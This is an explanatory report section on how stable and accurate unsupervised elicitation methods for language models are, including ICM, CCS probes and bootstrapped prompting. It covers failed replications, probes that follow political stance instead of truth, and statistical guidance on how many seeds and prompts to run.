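In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, published in January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe a failed attempt to reproduce ICM. They used the official code on two of the original datasets and confirmed with the ICM authors that their settings matched those behind the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On Gender, it rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%.

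A final accuracy of 46% is no better than guessing. Random labels added late in the search can't easily explain it, because they would pull accuracy down towards 50%, but the correct early labels would keep it above that. The search must have changed correct labels to wrong ones, or added new labels that were mostly wrong.

The Gender result declined less but is still poor. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy on this task when they asked the model without giving any examples, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the same baseline. A space at the end of the original prompts may explain part of this gap. Llama models usually attach a space to the front of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in one makes a number a more likely continuation than a word. The extra space doesn't explain the failed reproduction, because the published experiments used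 it too.

Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak accuracy would have given a much better result. But Shrivastava and colleagues found the peak by comparing the labels with the correct answers, which an analyst wouldn't have in a real application. They considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy, especially because accuracy stayed high only briefly. The search's own score may not have marked the peak either, since the search was using that score to accept changes while accuracy was falling. Qiu and colleagues recommend early stopping for their sampler, which raises the same difficulty.

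Shrivastava and colleagues don't report how many searches they ran or how many failed, so their post doesn't establish a failure rate. They write that other researchers had described similar problems to them. No commenter on the post disputes the failed reproduction. Roger, who ran the 2023 experiments on perpendicular CCS probes, co-wrote both the post and the revised ICM paper, so it is less likely that the group simply misunderstood the method.

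Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct answers could leak into the TruthfulQA experiments. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for this dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to the post, the actual rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all in one group, so if the model correctly marks one of them wrong, the rule marks the others wrong too. This can raise accuracy, and it probably also makes runs more alike, because the search sets fewer labels independently. I'd therefore give the ± 0.6 on TruthfulQA less weight than the figures for the other tasks.

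### Other attempts

A GitHub user, mychiffonn, wrote a small reimplementation called *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*. Four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples gave accuracies from 56% to 60%, far below the published 90.9%. These accuracies are close together but no better than the roughly 60% that Wen and colleagues measured for Llama without examples. The reimplementation used different models and omitted the repair step, so it isn't a direct test of the original method.

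Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to everyday moral judgments with four models and reported at least 81% accuracy on each. On commonsense questions from a second benchmark, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, Llama 8B improved only from 52% to 60%. These results are strong evidence that ICM can work, but the paper gives one accuracy per model and task, with no spread across repeated searches.

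In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how members of different groups would answer survey questions. They repeated the search from several random seeds and kept the labels with the highest score. In this report's terms, these are restarts within one run, as in the original CCS procedure. Restarts protect against a search getting stuck at a poor score, but not against a high-scoring set of wrong labels.

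With Llama 70B, prompt examples with ICM labels worked about as well as examples with correct labels. On two sets of survey questions, accuracy was 71.7% and 81.9% with ICM labels, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with correct ones. With a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, performance was worse with ICM-labeled examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether the score measures something useful beyond accuracy. They changed ICM's labels at random until they had a set that was equally accurate but less mutually predictable. Prompts with these labels did about eight points worse on the survey questions. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their own tasks. These results are a reason to prefer higher-scoring labels among equally accurate sets, but they don't show that the highest-scoring restart has the most accurate labels. Checking that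 would require the accuracies of the restarts that Mahbub and colleagues discarded.

### The cost of another search

Properly measuring how much ICM's results vary between seeds would require many complete searches, and each one takes a lot of compute. To check one proposed label, the search recomputes the mutual predictability, which takes one forward pass (one reading of a prompt by the model) for every example labelled so far. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes, or about 33,000 for 256 examples. Ten times as many examples would take a hundred times as many passes, and the prompts also get longer as the labelled set grows.

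The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper gives a much lower figure of two to three forward passes per label. The revised version reports the same numbers as iterations. On GSM8K, labeling 128 examples took 3.9 iterations per label. With an average of 64 examples already in the set, that comes to about 250 passes per label.

Shrivastava and colleagues report that a search over 256 examples with Llama 70B took hours on four high-end AI chips (H200s). If one search took three hours, repeating it with thirty seeds, the number Schouten and Bloem used for CCS, would take almost four days on the same machine for one dataset and one setting of α.

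### Bootstrapping instead of searching

Shrivastava and colleagues then asked which parts of ICM were needed. Their simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random, half "True" and half "False". This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels can't have taught the model which answers were right, so the examples must have helped in another way, such as by showing the format and making the task clearer.

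On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of the test accuracy of a prompt with correct labels. Prompts with very different labels can therefore have similar test accuracy, which is another reason not to treat a small spread in accuracy as evidence that separate runs produced the same labels, at least with short prompts.

Bootstrapping adds a feedback loop:

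1. The model labels a random subset of the data without any examples.
2. The analyst puts eight of those answers in the prompt, four "True" and four "False", and the model labels a new subset.
3. The analyst uses the new answers as examples for the next round, with a longer prompt.

When Shrivastava and colleagues also made the answers logically consistent after each round, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Results were similar whether the first round used random labels or the model's own guesses, and further rounds added at most a point or two. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the starting labels. However, the examples in each subset and prompt are still chosen at random, and the group doesn't quantify how much the results vary between runs.

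Balancing the examples also keeps the prompt from filling up with a single label, which is how ICM tends to collapse without its consistency checks. But it assumes that about half of the answers are true, which was roughly correct for these datasets.

Bootstrapping is much faster than ICM. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples, and a few minutes with prompts of up to 32. An analyst could repeat it dozens of times in the hours that one ICM search takes.

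These results made some researchers doubt that mutual predictability explains ICM's success. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' announcement of the method was enthusiastic at first, but later added that follow-up work by researchers he was mentoring had made him more sceptical. Another reader, who was also replicating the project, thought that consistency was a much larger factor. Bootstrapping doesn't settle the question, because choosing each new label based on the existing ones can raise mutual predictability indirectly.

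The feedback loop can also fail. In the fine-tuning version, the model labels 512 examples, trains on its own labels, and then labels the next 512. Three passes through about 2,000 training examples closed 91% to 99% of the gap to fine-tuning on correct labels. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about another 10 points, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes.

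A likely reason is the number of times the model trains on its own output. Three passes through the small dataset involve about 12 rounds of labelling and training, while one pass through the large dataset involves almost 60, so an early mistake has many more chances to influence later labels. Shrivastava and colleagues prevented the collapse by generating all the labels once and keeping them fixed, but then the larger dataset gave no improvement over the smaller one.

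## Whether agreement between runs shows that an answer is right

If two runs give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The earlier limit on disagreement therefore also gives a limit on accuracy, which can be calculated without labels. If two runs disagree on a share d of the questions, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. For example, two runs that agree on 76% of questions can't have an average accuracy above 88%.

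Agreement between runs does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. Two runs that agree on every question could both be right every time, or they could share many mistakes.

### The case for trusting agreement

Disagreement between CCS seeds also shows that an answer depends on the starting point, which has nothing to do with what the model represents. Statisticians have long used stability to judge groupings of unlabelled data. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) takes it as clear that completely unstable solutions aren't worth considering, but she doesn't think it follows that the most stable one is always the best.

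On ordinary datasets, stability and accuracy often go together. In Schouten and Bloem's thirty-seed test, CCS was most stable on the datasets where it was most accurate.

Agreement between runs would be strong evidence that an answer is right if the runs made independent mistakes. Two independent runs that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of the answers they share are right. But runs that use the same activations and the same loss will tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If their mistakes are identical, they agree on every question and only 80% of the shared answers are right.

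How far agreement should raise an analyst's confidence depends on how often a wrong feature would produce it too:

odds of truth after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if the runs track truth) / P(agreement if they track something else)

Suppose runs are equally likely to track truth or something else, and they agree closely 90% of the time when they track truth and 60% of the time when they don't. Close agreement then raises the probability that they track truth from 50% to 60%. If other salient features produce close agreement as often as truth does, the probability stays at 50%.

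### A result from clustering theory

An unsupervised probe sorts questions into two groups, much as a clustering algorithm does. Statisticians who use clustering also have no correct answers to check against. Many cluster several versions of the data and choose the number of clusters for which the results are most stable, meaning they differ least between versions.

Von Luxburg defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples. A convenient distance is the share of points that the two clusterings label differently, after renaming the clusters to minimize that share. With two clusters, renaming means flipping every answer, so sign ambiguity doesn't affect the distance.

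Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that for large samples, a clustering algorithm is stable if the objective it minimizes has a single best solution, and unstable if several solutions tie for best. They concluded that stability is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters, because it reflects symmetries in the data that may be unrelated to the right number.

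Suppose that truth and topic divide the data into four tight groups of equal size, at the corners of a rectangle. The groups lie 3 units from the middle along the truth axis and 2 units along the topic axis. K-means with two clusters minimizes the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Splitting by truth leaves each point about 2 units from its cluster's centre, while splitting by topic leaves it about 3 units away. The average squared distance is therefore lower for the split by truth, at about 4 rather than 9.

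| Distance from the middle: truth, topic | Cost of splitting by truth | Cost of splitting by topic | Result on large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 4 | 9 | Truth every time |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 4 | Topic every time |
| 3, 3 | 9 | 9 | Depends on the sample |

The first two rows are equally stable. The objective contains only distances, so exchanging the names "truth" and "topic" makes no difference to it.

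Von Luxburg gives a similar example with three clusters, two of them close together. When k-means has to form two clusters, it always merges the close pair. The result is stable even though two is the wrong number.

### How far the theorem applies to probes

The theorem assumes that the points are independent draws from one distribution, that each clustering uses a new sample, that the samples are large, and that the algorithm always finds the best solution. Ben-David and colleagues proved it for methods that assign points to cluster centres, such as k-means, and for spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that the number of optimal solutions fully determines whether k-means is stable.

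The theorem is harder to apply to a dataset of ordinary size. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) argue that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, there is no guaranteed limit on the gap between the stability of a finite sample and the true stability.

CCS also violates the theorem's assumption of a perfect optimizer, because gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. The thirty-seed test changed the starting point and kept the data fixed, whereas the theorem concerns new data. Disagreement between CCS seeds therefore doesn't prove that several solutions tie for best, since many runs could miss a single best solution. On small datasets, though, a tie is likely, because almost any labelling can bring the CCS loss close to zero.

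PCA is closer to the theorem's idealized algorithm, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The earlier eigenvalue calculation supports the same conclusion, because a large gap between the first two eigenvalues keeps the direction stable regardless of which feature it tracks.

### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

All four combinations of stability and accuracy have occurred in experiments with CCS:

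| | Typical run is right | Typical run is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Claims about cities, Llama-2-7b: 30 seeds scored 98–99% | Film reviews with Alice's opinion, Chinchilla: the seeds settled on her opinion instead of the sentiment |
| Unstable | ent_bank at the full stop, Llama-2-7b: median 93%, lowest 48% | rte at the answer word, Llama-2-7b: median 50%, range 46–61% |

Without labels, an analyst can tell which row a case belongs to, but not which column. Comparing answers between runs would at least reveal a problem in the unstable row. For example, the best and worst ent_bank probes scored 94% and 48%, so they must have disagreed on at least 46% of the questions.

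The stable row gives no such warning. Nor does the problem arise only with planted features like Alice's opinion. The sentiment direction in copa is one natural example, and a study from 2026 provides others. (ICM's collapse in replication is hard to place in the table, because nobody has reported how often it happens.)

### Political leaning instead of factual correctness

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to test prompting methods and probes on data with features that compete with truth.

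The test used maths problems from GSM8K, each paired with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer that matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in another tense changed most by less than 2.

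The LIAR dataset is more natural. It contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political stance, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except ensembles of principal components still matched stance better.

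Single-component PCA has no random start, so its runs agree perfectly, but it was among the methods that followed political stance. An analyst who trusted its answers because the runs agreed would be relying on a classifier of political opinion.

Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The researchers suggest that methods mostly find whichever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer which features are salient from the same results that salience is supposed to explain.

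Agreement can also arise on questions that have no correct answer. The same researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgments and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B, hoping for confident scores on the maths and intermediate scores on the politics. Most methods were about equally confident on both. In a blog post about the work, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct. If repeated runs all did this, their agreement would be high but would not show that the answers were right.

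### Combining 256 probes by consensus

Canavan and colleagues hoped that an ensemble would help, since truth might be among the features the model represents even if it isn't the most salient one. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components. One way of combining them, consensus weighting, works without labels:

1. Use the next probe to label every training example.
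2. Compare those labels with the labels from the ensemble built so far.
3. If they agree on more than half of the examples, give the probe a weight of 1. Otherwise give it a weight of −1, which reverses its answers.
4. Add the weighted probe to the ensemble and repeat.

Here is a constructed example with three probes and five questions, where a positive score means "Yes":

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Agreement with ensemble so far | Weight |
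|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | None yet | 1 |
| Probe 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 of 5 | −1 |
| Probe 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Final ensemble | 4 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | | |

Without the weights, probes 1 and 2 would largely cancel each other out. Reversing probe 2 resolves the sign ambiguity within the ensemble, but the whole ensemble could still have the wrong sign. For the unsupervised probing methods, Canavan and colleagues chose the overall sign that gave the higher AUROC, which requires labels. They also used labels to choose the layer, taking the one where CCS performed best on the original GSM8K data.

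With random probes, this procedure amplifies whatever feature many of the directions share. If political stance is the strongest division in the data, most random probes will pick up some of it, and reversing the ones that disagree makes the stance signal add up. This may be why ensembles of random probes still followed stance on LIAR. Averaging 256 probes should also make ensembles more alike, so close agreement between them would be even weaker evidence that they had found the right feature.

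Ensembles of principal components did better on LIAR, where they were the only methods to match correctness more closely than stance, but they failed on Civil Comments. One of the two weightings that Canavan and colleagues tried used labels from an easy number-comparison task to favour components that did well on it. The success on LIAR therefore isn't clear evidence that consensus works without labels.

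Another reason to doubt consensus among principal components is that their scores are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, so each new component is uncorrelated with the ensemble built so far. If the scores follow a bell curve, the component will agree with the ensemble on about half of the examples, and a few examples could decide whether its weight is 1 or −1. A new sample of questions might therefore reverse many of the weights. Canavan and colleagues don't describe redrawing the questions or report a spread across seeds for CCS or the random ensembles.

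They warn that failures like these could remain silent, since only labels exposed the problem on LIAR.

### A new seed is a small change

Von Luxburg points out that a clustering algorithm will return the same result if the data barely changes, whether or not the result means anything. She calls this trivial stability. Rerunning PCA on identical activations is an extreme case. Changing the seed of CCS is a stronger test, but it still keeps the prompt, language and model the same.

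The prompt tests in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* allow a comparison between seeds and prompts, although some of the six methods tested use labels. The paper alters multiple-choice questions with typos, extra spaces or reordered options, using three seeds to decide where the changes go. It also tests adding one worked example to the prompt, using four different examples in turn.

They then compared each method's decisions on the original and altered prompts. Their main score combines the overlap between the two sets of questions the model supposedly knows with the overlap between the two sets it supposedly doesn't, and is low if either is low. For a method that asks the model whether it needs more information, adding a worked example reduced the score on Mistral-7B to 0.037, where 1 would mean identical decisions. This is probably because the model copied the example's answer, which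 was "No".

The score was almost the same for all four worked examples, with a ± figure of 0.000. The paper calls such figures standard deviations in one place and variances in another, but even a variance that small means a standard deviation of about 0.02 at most. But adding any example almost completely changed which questions the method rejected. Each seed produces a different prompt, so the seeds don't measure run-to-run variation on a fixed prompt.

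Overall scores can hide such changes. Another method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer was correct. On Mistral-7B, the method's F1 score for detecting knowledge gaps was 0.50 both on the original prompts and across the three small changes, but reordering the options changed its decision on 37% of questions.

Switching methods can matter even more. On HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, two methods applied to the same model and prompt agreed on only 7% of questions. By the limit at the start of this section, their average accuracy was at most 53.5%.

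### Starting points, languages and models in knowledge extraction

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, compared several kinds of change in a single experiment. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for all the short factual statements it could give about an entity connected with ancient Babylon, such as King Hammurabi. They then asked about each new entity in the replies, and continued until no new ones appeared. This task differs from labelling statements true or false, but it also extracts what a model represents without using an answer key.

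The "seed" in their study is the entity they start from, not a random number. The table shows how similar the resulting lists of entities were between pairs of runs:

| What differed from the basic setup | Entities with a close match in the other run | Shared entities as a fraction of all entities in either list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% | 0.33 |
| Starting entity | 57.9% | 0.33 |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 57.2% | 0.32 |
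| Model | 49.7% | 0.27 |
| Language | 21.8% | 0.01 |

Giordano and Razniewski call the method highly robust to the starting entity, because changing it reduced close matches by only 0.4 points. But even plain reruns weren't very similar to each other. For two lists of equal length, a fraction of 0.33 means that they have half their entities in common. These reruns used temperature 0, which should make a model choose its most probable word each time, so even that setting doesn't guarantee repeatable output.

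The language result probably exaggerates how much the extracted knowledge changed. Exact matches between lists in different languages are naturally rare, and the researchers had to use a different model to judge close matches. Translating the lists into English raised close matches to 28.1%, still less than half the figure for plain reruns. The researchers also had to stop the Italian, German and French runs after 96 hours. The figure for models covers only the three models, out of six, that finished.

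Some of their results support the idea that agreement reflects knowledge. Entities missing from Wikidata, a public database, had close matches 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the most popular quarter of entities. A model's training data presumably contains more about popular entities, so its statements about them may be more accurate as well as more repeatable.

They also found that stability increased when they kept only the entities that appeared in all of three runs. When they compared this selection with the same selection from three other runs, close matches rose from 58.3% to 75%. But they deliberately did not study factual accuracy, and this filter would keep a nonexistent king if the model named him in every run.

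### Changes that should reverse the answer

A method that tracks truth should give the same answer when only the wording changes, but change its answer when the question changes. The methods that followed political stance on LIAR failed the second test, because they kept sorting statements by stance after the question changed to whether the statements were correct.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) apply a test of this kind to CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". In other pairs, one statement is the other with "not" added. They complete each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", then score all four texts with a CCS probe.

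Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for those of the harmful one. The two measures are

Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency is close to zero when the probe accepts one statement as strongly as it rejects the other. It is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

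Suppose a probe gives s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89. Both differences inside the squares are 0.03 in size, and both signs are positive, so Polar Consistency is 0.0009. The Contradiction Index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17. Both values are good, and the probe favours the safe statement.

Exchanging the scores of the two statements makes the probe favour the harmful one just as strongly. The squared differences do not change. Both signs become negative, so their product is still positive, and the Contradiction Index contains the same two products. Each measure therefore has exactly the same value whether a probe consistently accepts harmful claims or consistently rejects them. Sadiekh and colleagues give a similar example, in which one case scores 0.001 and 0.17 on the two measures and the other scores 0.003 and 0.20.

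The measures can still expose a probe that ignores meaning. On larger models, when Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", Polar Consistency changed by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between the two ways of writing pairs changed them by an average of only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes evidently responded to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. However, the analysis included only models on which the probe had separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, so selecting the models required labels.

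Sadiekh and colleagues trained each probe ten times and averaged the results, but didn't report the spread. They also don't say whether they averaged the probes' scores or the two measures computed from them. This matters because CCS can return either sign. If five runs score a text 0.92 and five with the opposite sign score it 0.08, the average is 0.5, which makes ten confident probes look like one that has learned nothing.

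## How many runs to require

Elicitation papers have used very different numbers of runs. Wen and colleagues averaged ICM results over three runs, Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 seeds per dataset, and Farquhar and colleagues used 50. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where results also depend heavily on the seed, have debated the question for longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) suggests power analysis rather than a specific number of runs. This means deciding what you want to detect and calculating how many runs that takes.

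An analyst studying an elicitation method may want to know its average accuracy, whether it occasionally fails, whether a set of restarts contains a good solution, or how consistently it answers a particular question. These aims require very different numbers of runs. Each number is calculated from assumptions about variation between runs and is not an official standard.

### Average accuracy

Suppose an analyst has labels for a benchmark and wants to know a method's average accuracy across seeds. The usual 95% interval is

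ā ± t · s/√n

Here ā is the mean accuracy of n runs and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t is larger for small n, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. It is 4.30 for 3 runs and 2.05 for 30. The table gives the half-width of the interval in percentage points:

| Runs | s = 1 point | s = 5 points | s = 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 17 |
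| 10 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The last column uses the spread that Schouten and Bloem measured for CCS on snli at the answer word. Three runs with a mean of 71% would give an interval from 36% to 106%, which is too wide to be useful. On the simple statements, the spread was mostly below 1 point, so three runs would be plenty.

Three runs are also enough for many ordinary benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, describes running each model three times per benchmark, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. But on one benchmark with only 100 questions, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points, which makes the mean of three runs uncertain by about ±7.7 points. The variation came from sampling the models' words at random, which CCS doesn't do, so the figures are weak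 evidence of how much CCS varies.

An analyst has to estimate s before planning the number of runs, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate it. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) calculated in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a reinforcement learning tutorial, that five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by about 6% on average and can easily underestimate it by 40%. In their example, a researcher who underestimates it by 40% plans 7 runs per method when 17 are needed. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs and then using more runs than the calculation requires.

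A larger pilot makes the average more precise, which doesn't help if the average is the wrong summary. In the earlier ent_bank example, a third of runs score 59% and the rest 93%. With three runs, there is about a 30% chance that all of them would score 93% and the analyst would report 93 ± 0. With ten runs, that chance falls below 2%, but the average would still mislead someone who plans to run the method once, because a single run scores either 59% or 93%.

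The remedy is to show every run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend publishing all individual results and plotting the fraction of runs that exceed each score. In this example, the curve would stay at 100% up to a score of 59, then drop to 67% and stay there until 93.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to limit the effect of a few extreme scores. It's a poor choice for elicitation if reported alone. If 16 of 20 runs score 90% and the other four score 50%, the interquartile mean is 90%, because it discards the bottom five runs, including all four failures.

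### Comparing two methods

Showing that one method is more accurate than another usually takes more runs than estimating the accuracy of either. Let σ be the standard deviation across runs for both methods and Δ the true difference between their averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives 16 seeds per method for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. With CCS's 14-point spread on snli, a 10-point difference would take 31 seeds per method and a 5-point difference 124.

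*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports similar numbers for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model. Confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. Yet across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended. Because some properties of a model vary much more between seeds than others, an analyst should measure the spread of the specific quantity in the claim.

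With too few runs, two groups of runs of the same method can appear to differ significantly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* splits ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five that differ only in their seeds, and reports a highly significant difference between them on a standard test. Colas and colleagues got a similar result with another algorithm (p = 0.031). They estimated that with five runs per group, a test based on bootstrapping (redrawing the observed runs at random to see how much their average changes) gives a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against bootstrapping with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads.

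Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, suggest comparing two methods by how often one beats the other. They count a method as better if the result is statistically significant and the method could plausibly win at least 75% of paired runs. In simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. Their test, with 50 runs per method, missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

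Pairing also removes variation that both methods share. If a badly worded prompt lowers the accuracy of CCS and a closed-form method by the same amount, it doesn't affect the difference between them. An analyst should therefore give both methods the same prompts and question samples.

### Ruling out an occasional failure

Someone who will run a method only once may care less about its average than about the chance of a very bad result. Suppose each run fails with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

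f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three successful runs don't rule out that a method fails more often than it succeeds. If one run in five fails, all three runs will succeed about half the time. This is the main weakness of three-run averages for ICM, whose search can collapse into giving every example the same label.

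A single failure in 30 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%. An analyst who allows for one failure needs 93 runs to bring the bound down to 5%.

To count failures, an analyst has to define them. On a benchmark, a failure can be a run whose accuracy falls below some threshold, such as 60%. It's important to choose the threshold before seeing the results, because it's easy to pick one afterwards that every run passes.

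Without labels, the analyst needs another way to identify failed runs. The answers show when a run has collapsed into one label. The analyst can also count a run as a failure if it agrees with the majority of runs on fewer than, say, 80% of questions, after flipping its answers if that raises agreement. This rule finds unusual runs, which aren't necessarily wrong. If nine runs in ten follow the topic of the statements and the tenth follows truth, the rule will count the only correct run as the failure.

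### Finding one good restart

When a method keeps only one of several restarts, most of them can be bad as long as one is good and the analyst can identify it. If each restart has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With fourteen restarts, it is about 96%.

If loss is unrelated to accuracy, these extra restarts don't help. Picking the restart with the lowest loss is then the same as picking one at random, and it succeeds 20% of the time however many restarts the analyst runs.

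Extra restarts can even do harm. Suppose that 20% of restarts find the truth, 10% find a wrong feature with a lower loss, and 70% get stuck at a higher loss. The restart with the lowest loss is right only if at least one restart finds the truth and none finds the wrong feature, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ:

| Restarts | At least one finds the truth | The one with the lowest loss finds the truth |
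|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 42% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 4% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often wrong features reach a lower loss than truth in real data. But Farquhar and colleagues showed that the CCS objective allows this. An analyst with a labelled benchmark can check for it by plotting loss against accuracy for every restart, including the ones the method would discard.

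Burns and colleagues used ten restarts in each run of CCS, so measuring its stability over 30 runs requires training 300 probes. A report should state how many restarts each run contained and how the method chose among them. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting a maximum instead of final scores changed results by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

### The answer to one question

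An analyst may also want to know how consistently a method answers one particular question. Suppose that 24 of 30 runs label a statement true. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, shows what share of all possible runs would probably do the same:

| Runs that answer "true" | 95% interval for the share of all runs |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
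| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

If 8 of 10 runs answer "true", it's still slightly uncertain whether most runs would, while 24 of 30 makes it fairly clear that they would. More runs only measure the method's own tendency more precisely, and neither fraction is the probability that the statement is true.

The analyst has to align the signs of the runs before counting, since reversed copies of the same probe would otherwise cancel out.

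### Thirty seeds can be worth one run

All these calculations assume independent runs. Runs that share a prompt aren't independent if the claim is about how the method performs across prompts, because they share whatever error that prompt causes.

Suppose that average accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between seeds on the same prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. These figures are illustrative. With m prompts and r seeds for each, the variance of the overall average is

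8²/m + 3²/(m · r)

The standard error is its square root. Here are three ways to spend 30 runs:

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seeds on one prompt | 64 + 0.3 = 64.3 | 8.0 points |
| 3 seeds on each of 10 prompts | 6.4 + 0.3 = 6.7 | 2.6 points |
| 1 seed on each of 30 prompts | 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4 | 1.6 points |

An analyst who used only one prompt wouldn't notice the problem. The 30 accuracies would differ by only a few points, and the usual formula would give an interval of about ±1.1 points, although the typical error is 8 points.

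Using a new prompt for every run gives the smallest error, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from seeds. Running three seeds on each of ten prompts lets the analyst estimate the seed variance and the prompt variance separately. The average variance within prompts estimates the seed variance. Subtracting a third of it from the variance of the ten prompt averages estimates the variance between prompts. The interval for overall accuracy should treat the ten prompt averages as the observations, which gives about ±6 points in this example.

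If the analyst will always use the same prompt, variation between prompts doesn't matter. Thirty seeds then give a standard error of about half a point, but the result applies only to that prompt.

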